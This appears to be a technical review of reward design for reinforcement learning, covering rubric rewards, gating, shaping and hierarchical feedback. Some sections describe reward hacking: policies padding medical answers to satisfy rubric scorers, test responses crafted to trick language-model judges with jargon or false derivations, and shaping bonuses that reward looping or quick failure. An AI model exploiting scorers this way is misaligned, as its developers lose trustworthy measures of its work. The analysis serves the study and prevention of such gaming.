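Wu and Lai and their colleagues used the same few criteria for every question. Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics written for a particular prompt, because a good answer about a fever must cover different things from a good answer about a tax return. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish fixed principles that apply to every prompt, rubrics for individual prompts, and rubrics that change as the policy improves.

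Language models usually write the rubrics for individual prompts, so human judgement may enter only through reference answers. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, rely more on human judgement. Their system writes a new rubric at every turn of an emotional-support conversation, since someone who first needs reassurance may later want advice. Unlike HERON, which derives comparisons from criteria, it learns criteria from human comparisons. The researchers collected 2,800 pairs of responses, had three people judge each pair, and rewarded the rubric writer when its criteria gave the preferred response a higher score.

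The method's improvement on EMPA, a test of empathy in conversation, depended heavily on which language model was the judge. The method raised the best score from 28 to 84 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only from 25 to 38 with GPT-5.5.

During training, a language model also does most of the scoring, although a program can check some criteria, such as whether the answer contains the right number. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no criteria are easy to combine but coarse, while written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number. Scales with a description of each level are a compromise between the two.

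The default way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. The main alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating, which gives an overall judgement guided by explicit criteria. In a weighted sum, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad responses more widely on one criterion than on another. If a judge typically gives 0.9 for a correct diagnosis and 0.1 for a wrong one, but 0.6 for a kind tone and 0.4 for a cold one, then with equal weights, getting the diagnosis right adds four times as much to the total as being kind.

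### How a weighted sum can reward worse answers

A more serious problem is that a response can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this in medical advice. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria, then measures coverage (the model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training).

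Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and important advice was often hard to find. In one case, the instruction to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters into the answer. A language model scored both measures, so the result doesn't directly show what doctors would think of the answers. Two language-model judges that compared answers without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. However, both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

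The problem was visible in the reward before training began. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. That drop was no larger than the change of about one point caused by rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. For example, a group might have three equally weighted criteria, one of which is a reminder to drink fluids. In a weighted sum, the reminder always earns a third of the group's weight. Under ProRubric, it earns credit only if the response also meets the other two criteria. If the policy meets each of those 10% of the time, independently, the reminder is worth an average of 1% of the group's weight.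 ProRubric also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the way of combining scores caused part of the loss. But appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. Showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one score recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as ProRubric did. An overall judgement can therefore be a reasonable alternative to a more elaborate formula.

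### Essential criteria as a gate

A large enough weight can protect an important criterion, as with ranked criteria, but a gate gives the same protection without one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one in RLR3, a method for training models that answer questions about images. Several language models draft a rubric for each question, and another step merges the drafts. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is

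reward = m_content × m_format × Σ wₖsₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is its score, from 0 to 1. The format mask, m_format, is 0 if the response has a fault such as endless repetition, and 1 otherwise. The content mask, m_content, is 0 in two cases, and 1 otherwise:

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5;
- at least two essential criteria score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

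For example, a user might show the model a photograph of a station departure board and ask when a train leaves and from which platform. The essential criteria are giving the time (weight 3) and the platform (weight 2). The additional criteria are mentioning a delay (weight 2) and naming the train company (weight 1).

| Response | Weighted sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right time, wrong platform, both extras | 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 0 |
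| Right time and platform, no extras | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Half credit for time, right platform, no extras | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half credit for both, no extras | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives a higher score to the response that would send the traveller to the wrong platform. The gate prevents this, but it also gives no credit to an answer that is half right on both points.

RLR3 first stretches the scores on each criterion to make differences within a group of responses clearer. If every response passes but the scores differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If one response scores 0.95 on both essential criteria and the rest of its group score 1, both of its scores become 0.5, and the gate gives this nearly perfect response a reward of zero.

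Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with training that checks only the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model, using three sets of questions, and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training questions | Final answer only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The scores in both columns are somewhat inflated, because the reported model is the saved version with the best average on these same benchmarks. RLR3 adds the rubric, the stretching and the gate together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributes.

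### When every response fails the gate

RLR3 trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the methods that learn from differences within a group of responses. It measures how much better response i is than the rest by its advantage:

advantage of response i = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, every reward is 0. As with any sparse reward, the policy learns nothing from the group, even if some responses were much closer to passing than others.

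Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria and the policy meets each one half the time, independently. A response then passes the gate 12.5% of the time, and a group of eight, the size used for RLR3, contains no passing response 34% of the time. If the policy meets each criterion only 30% of the time, that figure rises to 80%. With a weighted sum, a response that meets two of the criteria would still score higher than one that meets none.

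RLR3 partly solves this problem by stretching the scores. Suppose the task is to copy the text on a sign, and all eight responses fail, with scores from 0.1 to 0.4. Stretching raises the best score to 0.5 and lowers the worst to 0. The best response can then pass the gate if it fully meets the other essential criteria, so the policy learns to copy the text more accurately. But if all eight responses pick the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, they all score 0 and stretching can't separate them. Yu and colleagues also removed questions on which the starting model always earned some credit for every essential criterion. This saves computing time but keeps the questions on which every response fails.

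Some gates are softer. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a response that breaks a strict rule a penalty score for that part of the rubric, but still counts the other parts in a weighted average. Near misses can then earn different rewards, although strong scores on other parts can again offset a violation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead builds a graph of which criteria depend on which others, and adjusts the scores accordingly before adding them up.

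If a policy rarely passes, it is probably better to start with a weighted sum and add a gate once most groups contain at least one success. The gate matters most for criteria such as a correct diagnosis, where extra detail can't make up for a failure.

### Preventing undeserved credit

A gate protects an essential criterion only if the scores are accurate. RLR3 therefore uses a program to score criteria where possible. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a departure time, and the program compares it with the correct value. For criteria that need interpretation, the language model compares the response with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In a sample of the rubrics, programs could check about 61% of the criteria.

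Yu and colleagues also withhold the image from the scoring model, because the model might work out the answer itself and give the response credit for it. When the model extracts a value for a program to check, they withhold the correct value too, because the model might copy that instead of taking the value from the response.

To test these precautions, they constructed 1,000 bad responses: 250 without a final answer, 250 off-topic, 250 with plausible wrong answers and 250 designed to trick the scorer. The tricks included replacing the answer with impressive jargon, and writing out complicated mathematics and claiming that it simplified to the right result. The table shows how often the scorer gave undeserved credit, in per cent, and how accurate it was on ordinary responses.

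| Setup | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Designed to trick | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 | 95.0 |
| Scorer sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 | 94.9 |
| Scorer sees the correct values | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 94.6 |
| No checking by programs | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 95.3 |

The precautions help, but an error rate of 18% on deceptive responses is still high, because training will reinforce any trick the policy finds. Accuracy on ordinary responses would not have revealed the difference, since it is nearly the same in every row and slightly higher without the programs. Developers should therefore test a scorer on deliberately bad responses as well as typical ones.

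### Treating verdicts as evidence of quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding points for a different reason. Two responses can get the same total by meeting different criteria, even when one set was much harder to meet. The points show how much each criterion should count, but not how well it separates good responses from poor ones.

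Their alternative, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows a method that test designers use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. It assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z, and that the probability of meeting criterion j is

P(meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A neural network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and training keeps updating it. The reward is the value of z that maximises

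Σⱼ log P(verdict on criterion j, given z) − z²/(2σ²).

The last term comes from assuming that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2, and that a and σ are both 1. A response that meets only the easy criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and one that meets only the hard criterion gets about 0.6. They would tie if the two criteria were worth equal points. The difference in reward depends on the choice of Φ. If the logistic function replaced Φ, the order of the responses would depend only on the sum of aⱼ over the criteria they meet, which is another weighted sum.

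Yazdani and colleagues prove that, if their model is correct and the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points gives the clearest possible signal at every level of quality. The practical gains are less certain. They trained three models on four sets of prompts in medicine, science and general tasks, and measured the average percentage of criteria met. RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 percentage points with Qwen3.5-4B, but trailed by 0.2 with Qwen3.5-2B and led by only 0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run, so even the 1.7-point lead could be partly due to chance.

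The formula alone also seems to help little. RRT did about as well as the weighted sum when each criterion's difficulty was set from how often responses met it instead of being predicted from the text, so most of the gain with Qwen3.5-4B seems to come from the predictions. However, RRT produced shorter responses with all three models, which is encouraging given how long the medical answers became under a weighted sum.

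The stronger argument for RRT may be that it saves time, because judging was the slowest part of each training step that the researchers timed. RRT can estimate which criterion would reveal most about the current responses, have the judge score that one, update its estimates and choose again. It scored within 0.1 points of a weighted sum of all the criteria when only half of them were judged. On the medical and science prompts, this cut the time per training step by 24% to 29%.

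RRT assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. Yazdani and colleagues found that the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, and that much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. The assumption is reasonable for a rubric that checks understanding of one scientific idea, but doubtful for one that combines accuracy, brevity and kindness, because a response can easily improve on one of these and get worse on another.

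RRT also ignores the designer's points when it calculates the reward. If the easy criterion in the earlier example is telling the patient to call an ambulance and the hard one is naming a rare disease, RRT gives the higher reward to the response that names the disease but leaves out the ambulance. For such a rubric, a developer could apply a gate first and use RRT only to compare the responses that pass, although Yazdani and colleagues did not test this combination.

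## Adding auxiliary signals when success is rare

If a program must pass every test, or an answer must pass a gate, a weak policy earns no reward on most attempts. An auxiliary signal is anything a developer adds to the main reward to help learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. It can show the policy which failures came close, but it can also lead the policy to pursue the signal instead of the task, so a developer should first check whether the policy needs one.

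### Measuring how rare success is

If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate per attempt | Any success in 8 attempts | Any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% |

More attempts help, but a policy with a 1% success rate would need 178 attempts per problem to have the same 83% chance of at least one success that a policy with a 20% success rate has with eight. GRPO also needs at least one failure in the group. At a success rate of 95%, 66% of groups of eight contain only successes and provide no learning signal.

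The average success rate can be a poor guide to how many groups of attempts contain a success. If a policy solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the others, its average is 20%, but only 49% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. A better check is to sample one group for each of a few hundred problems and count the groups with both successes and failures. If 300 attempts at similar problems all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%.

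*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run without such a check. The reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task. The remedy was an easier task, a curriculum of gradually harder tasks, and a test of group diversity before training.

### When the main reward is enough

Strong pretrained models often succeed on enough attempts to learn from test results alone. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, a software-engineering agent whose only training reward was for verified task completion. Its results on SWE-bench-style tests, which use real software issues, were among the best for open models at the time.

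*VerlTool* (2025) uses an equally strict reward for an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The agent gets 1 if it finishes normally and every test passes, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that time out, crash or grow too long get 0, but the training code leaves them out of the policy update. This avoids training the policy against a good repair because the test server was slow, but it also means the policy doesn't learn to avoid overlong attempts.

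If the success rate is too low, a developer can try to raise it before reinforcement learning starts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. This helped the agent interact correctly with its environment. After more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent solved 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

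Rejection fine-tuning needs some successes to imitate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. They tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment, but none of them worked. The model eventually solved the task when they added easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm. The result comes from one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods because no official code was available. Still, adding easier examples takes little effort and doesn't change the reward, so it is a sensible first step.

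### How a bonus for progress can go wrong

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a simple example of a harmful bonus. A cyclist starts four moves from a goal. Each move earns −1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, so a move forward before the final one now earns 2, while a move back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and with no discounting or time limit, the cyclist can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

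Discounting can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 from the start and going straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the best policy still reaches the goal. At 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106. A bonus that worked in one experiment can therefore fail after a change to an apparently unrelated setting.

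In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

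### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the cycling example, let the potential be 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions before the goal. With no discounting, a move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

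The same cancellation happens over a whole trajectory, from state s₀ to state sₙ. Each bonus is discounted like any other reward, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Likewise, in any later state s, the Q-value of every action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same.

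The potential must be zero at the end of an episode when episodes can end in different states. Otherwise the agent keeps the discounted potential of its final state, and the bonus rewards ending in high-potential states whether or not they are successes. In the cycling example, setting the potential to zero at the goal makes the last move lose 9, so the direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as before.

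Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other kind of bonus can lead to a worse policy in some tasks unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, and that later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. This extension is useful for learned potentials, which developers may want to update during training.

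The ideal potential is the best return available from each state. The shaped value of every state is then zero, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows this potential in advance, but a rough estimate can help. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, roughly minus the number of steps the agent would need.

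Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding the potential to an agent's initial Q-values leads to the same updates as giving it the bonus throughout training. Potential-based shaping therefore helps only as much as the potential improves the agent's initial guess.

Potential-based shaping has another limitation in language-model training. GRPO usually compares the total rewards of responses to one prompt. The responses all start from the same state, so a correct potential-based bonus changes their total rewards by the same amount. With a potential of 0.3 at the prompt and no discounting, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7, and the advantages don't change. The bonus can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps.

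### Predicting success from earlier attempts

A developer can also learn a signal from the outcomes of past attempts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward model called eVTA₀. At each step, it predicts the probability that the robot will eventually succeed, given the task description and recent camera images.

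Only the end of an attempt has a label, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. At each earlier step, the training target is the prediction for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of the model. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 when the robot lifts a bowl and 0.7 one step later, when the bowl is above the plate. Training then moves the 0.4 towards 0.7. In other attempts the robot drops the bowl after lifting it, and the low predictions that follow lower the prediction for lifting. That prediction settles near the average of the next-step predictions, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the attempt.

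A simpler approach is to use the final outcome as the target for every step. Both approaches have the same correct answer on average, but the simpler one is noisier, because a nearly perfect attempt that fails at the last moment gets a target of 0 at every step. When Wu and colleagues compared them, eVTA₀'s predictions followed the progress of expert demonstrations much more closely (a consistency score of 0.84 against 0.37), but the simpler approach estimated the final outcome slightly better (a mean squared error of 0.04 against 0.06).

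The model is Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. It receives the five most recent observations from two cameras. Wu and colleagues trained it on 1,600 attempts at simulated tasks, 890 of them successful. They gave each failed attempt a label between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembled successful ones, so the labels record more than success or failure.

During policy training, the reward at each step is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of success. Using p itself would encourage long attempts, because every extra step would add to the total reward. Wu and colleagues trained a robot policy with GRPO for 6,400 episodes on each of four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The success rate rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. The table shows the results on the group with the longest tasks.

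| Reward | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 |
| Hand-written reward | +2.2 |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 |
| Robometer, trained mainly on expert demonstrations | −13.8 |

Robometer often kept giving high scores after an attempt had gone wrong, which may explain why it did so badly. Models that learn mainly from expert demonstrations are trained on few mistakes, while a policy in training makes many. The comparison should be read with caution because the listed configuration has a single random seed, and the 6,400 episodes don't seem to include the 1,600 attempts that Wu and colleagues used to train eVTA₀.

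On two tasks with a real robot arm, eVTA₀ was updated between two rounds of policy training. Successes rose from 32 to 42 out of 50 when the robot moved a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate, and from 30 to 43 when it picked up a shuttlecock. A version trained once on the same amount of data reached 36 and 39. The improvement over the starting policy is convincing, but with so few trials, the advantage of updating eVTA₀ could be due to chance.

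eVTA₀ cannot help a policy that never succeeds, because it learns what success looks like from successful attempts. Wu and colleagues started from a policy that had already learned from one demonstration per simulated task, partly to make sure that it sometimes succeeded at each.

The reward also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because p − 1 is not a difference between potentials. Suppose a robot can end an episode by knocking an object off the table after 10 steps, with an average predicted probability of success of 0.3, for a total reward of −7. A careful attempt that succeeds after 200 steps, with an average prediction of 0.9, gets −20, so the policy would do better by failing quickly. This is much less of a problem if failed attempts always run until the time limit.

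A developer could keep the guarantee by using p as the potential. The policy would receive the ordinary reward for success, plus the change in p at each step, with the potential set to zero at the end. Lifting the bowl securely would add a bonus, and letting it slip would subtract the same amount. This would have no effect on GRPO if GRPO compares total rewards, so the developer would need an algorithm that assigns credit step by step.

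### Scoring the steps of an argument

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning, while an ordinary reward model scores the finished answer. Process reward models are usually trained to predict whether each step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the approach well known.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) offers some recent evidence in favour of auxiliary signals. Chu trained LLaMA-3-8B with GRPO, using either an ordinary reward model or the sum of a process model's step scores as the reward. With the step scores, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 44.5% to 50.2%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. These are averages over three runs with one base model.

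However, that model already solved 34.2% of the MATH problems before this training, so success was not rare. Prakash and Buvanesh's negative result comes from a task where success never occurred. The two findings are compatible, because denser rewards can help a policy make better use of its successes but may not be enough to produce the first one.

Adding up step scores creates the same kind of problem as the cycling bonus. If scores run from 0 to 1, a solution with five steps scoring 0.9 each gets 4.5, while one with ten steps scoring 0.8 each gets 8. The policy can increase its reward by splitting a step in two or adding trivial but correct steps. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum would remove this incentive. Rewarding the change in the estimated chance of reaching the right answer would also remove it, and this reward would be potential-based if the potential is zero at the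 end.

Another option is to divide the score of a finished response among its parts. Zhang (2025) explains in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that reward models are often inaccurate on unfinished text because they were trained on complete responses. Zhang's method, SCAR, divides the score using the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each part with its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added.

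For example, suppose a response has two phrases. The first alone scores 0.2, the second alone scores 0.4, and both together score 1. The first phrase adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. The second phrase gets the remaining 0.6. The shares add up to the original score, so without discounting, each response's total reward and the best policy stay the same. However, an exact calculation requires scores for responses with parts missing, which may be as far from the reward model's training data as unfinished responses are.

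### Reading errors from brain activity

People can also provide a signal without answering questions. When someone notices a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. (This potential is unrelated to the potential function Φ.) *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used these responses to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past four obstacles.

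Kim trained a small neural network to predict whether a two-second recording contains an error response. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes, and each test used a person whose data had been left out of training. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people. The auxiliary reward at each step is 1 minus the predicted probability of an error. The total reward adds a weighted version of this to the main reward, which rewards success and penalizes collisions.

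In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test episodes with the brain signal and in none without it. A hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path reached 54%. The results varied widely between people and runs, with standard deviations of 39 and 45 points. Kim also tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the brain signal, and the highest weight gave the best overall returns.

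The experiment shows that a policy can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people can train a robot by watching it, because Kim replayed old recordings instead of having anyone watch the simulated arm. A program presumably decided when the arm had made a mistake, and in a real application the person would have to make that judgement. People's attention would also drift over 150 episodes of 1,000 steps.

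This reward can also change which policy is best. It is never negative, so the arm can gain by prolonging the episode, a problem Wu and colleagues avoided by subtracting 1. With a weight of 0.1 and a predicted error probability of 0.2, an arm that does nothing objectionable collects 80 points over 1,000 steps. If success ends the episode, the reward for success must outweigh the points the arm would lose by finishing early.

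### Learning a shaping function across tasks

MeRLa, the main subject of Chu's paper, learns an auxiliary reward from many tasks before policy training begins. A network with fewer than a million parameters takes numerical representations of the prompt and the response and returns one score. During policy training, the total reward is the ordinary reward plus 0.3 times this score.

MeRLa trains the total reward to rank the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one, using a Bradley-Terry loss over 64 tasks. A second loss term encourages the rewards to spread out, and a third is meant to keep the score close to a potential-based form. With GRPO, MeRLa raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 84.3% to 90.8% and MATH accuracy from 44.5% to 53.4%. It also improved on the process reward model, from 50.2% to 55.8% on MATH.

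MeRLa can change which policy is best, although Chu claims that it doesn't. The auxiliary score is a sum of differences between potentials, so it depends only on the first and last states. Chu concludes that the policy can't affect the score, but the policy chooses the last state, which is the finished response, and MeRLa doesn't set that state's potential to zero. Suppose response A has an ordinary reward of 1 and an auxiliary score of 0, while response B has 0.8 and 1. If the auxiliary score has a weight of 0.3, A's total is 1 and B's is 1.1, so B becomes the preferred response.

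The third term in the loss doesn't prevent this. Any score for a finished response has the required form if the potential is zero until the response is complete, so even a perfect result on that term wouldn't ensure that the best policy stays the same. Chu's results also suggest that the guarantee doesn't hold. A bonus that kept the guarantee would add the same amount to every response to a prompt and have no effect on GRPO, but MeRLa changed GRPO's results considerably.

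MeRLa is better described as a second reward model than as a form of shaping. It may still be useful, since the reported gains are large and appeared with three training algorithms. Comparing it with one ordinary reward model fitted to all the same pairs could show whether the separate shaping network is necessary. All the results come from LLaMA-3-8B. Developers should test MeRLa for over-optimisation, as they would any other learned reward.

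### Limiting the signal's influence

When an auxiliary signal lacks the guarantee, a developer can fade it out, bound it or rank it below the main reward.

Fading an auxiliary signal means lowering its weight to zero during training, so that the policy finishes by learning from the main reward alone. With groups of eight, it is reasonable to start fading when the success rate is about 20% on most problems, because most groups then contain a success. Kim suggests the opposite schedule, starting with a low weight on brain signals and increasing it. That makes sense if the signals reflect preferences that the main reward leaves out, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles, because fading them out would then remove part of what people want.

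Bounding limits how much the auxiliary signal can add over a whole episode. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the auxiliary total is always between 0 and 0.1. Lowering the success rate by more than 10 percentage points then always lowers the expected total reward. The limit has to apply to the episode total, since even 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. However, the bound doesn't limit the signal's influence in a GRPO group where every attempt fails. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so auxiliary rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 have the same effect there as 0, 0.5 and 1.

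Ranking the auxiliary signal below the main reward avoids the need to choose a weight for it. In HERON, surrogate signals for code count only when two programs tie on the more important criteria. A similar rule for GRPO would use only the main reward in groups with mixed results, and only the auxiliary signal in groups where every attempt fails. With eight attempts per group, the auxiliary signal would be used in 92% of groups at a 1% success rate and 17% at a 20% success rate, so it would fade out without a schedule as the policy improves. If the success rate stays near zero, however, the policy will keep learning almost entirely from the auxiliary signal, and the developer should stop and add easier problems.

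## Giving feedback on stages and subgoals

Success can be rare because a task is long. If a task has five stages and the policy completes each one half the time, it completes all five only about 3% of the time. Feedback on each stage can distinguish an attempt that fails immediately from one that fails just before the end. A developer can use this feedback to train a two-level agent, or to build a single reward that depends on the stage the agent has reached.

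### An agent with two levels

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. When the low-level policy succeeds or runs out of time, the high-level policy picks the next subgoal. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent leaving a building. The agent's subgoals are to go to the elevator, take it down and walk out.

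The low-level policy usually gets a reward of 1 when it comes close enough to the subgoal and 0 otherwise, and a program can often check whether it did. The high-level policy needs a reward for choosing subgoals that lead to the final goal, which is harder to specify. But the high-level policy makes far fewer decisions. If an attempt lasts 225 steps and each subgoal gets 15 of them, it chooses 15 subgoals.

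People can also judge these choices more easily. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, point out that people can follow and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" much more easily than the forces at a robot's joints. They also warn that a decomposition that fits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best policy. For example, a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors may fail to open a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

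A person can give feedback on the subgoal or on the actions taken to reach it. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes three responses. The person can confirm that the subgoal and the actions were both right, supply a better subgoal, or supply better actions for a subgoal that was right. The person could also compare the outcomes of two subgoals instead of naming the correct one.

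### Correcting the subgoals first

Le and colleagues call their method hierarchical guidance. An expert first demonstrates the task a few times, and the agent then practises:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the expert says whether it succeeded. If it did, the expert gives no further feedback.
2. If it failed, the expert names the right subgoal at each point where the agent chose one.
3. The expert goes through the attempt in order and checks whether the agent reached each subgoal, stopping at the first wrong choice or the first failure.
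4. If the agent chose the right subgoal but failed to reach it, the expert gives the right action at each step of that segment.
5. Both policies train to imitate the expert's answers.

Suppose the agent leaving the building has three subgoals of 50 actions each, and it reaches the elevator but presses the wrong buttons. The expert gives one overall verdict, three subgoals, two checks and 50 action labels, 56 answers in total. Labelling every action would take 150 answers plus the verdict. The expert also avoids labelling what the agent did after the mistake, when it may have been somewhere it should never have gone.

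Le and colleagues prove a limit on the expert's effort under simplified assumptions. If a subgoal has 1,024 candidate policies, one of which matches the expert, and the agent follows the majority of those remaining, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The expert therefore labels actions for that subgoal at most 10 times. Neural networks don't learn by eliminating candidates, so the proof explains why the method saves labels but doesn't predict how many a real project would need.

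In another version, the expert corrects only the subgoals and the low-level policy learns by reinforcement. This is useful when people know what to do next but can't control the robot. Le and colleagues found that learning was much faster with expert feedback than with hierarchical reinforcement learning alone, both on a maze and on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. Their methods also needed far fewer labels than standard imitation learning.

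### Why old judgements become misleading

Unlike an ordinary policy, a high-level policy that learns from the results of its choices can be misled by old results, because the low-level policy that carries out those choices changes during training. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block around an obstacle. Early in training, the high-level policy picks a subgoal on the far side, and the low-level policy jams the block against the obstacle. The stored record makes this subgoal look like a bad choice, even after the low-level policy has learned to reach it easily.

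A subgoal can also become less useful as the agent improves. A subgoal two centimetres away may be the best choice while a robot arm is still clumsy, but a waste of time once the arm is skilled. Feedback that was correct when someone gave it is then out of date. Researchers call this non-stationarity, because the same subgoal in the same state leads to different results as training continues.

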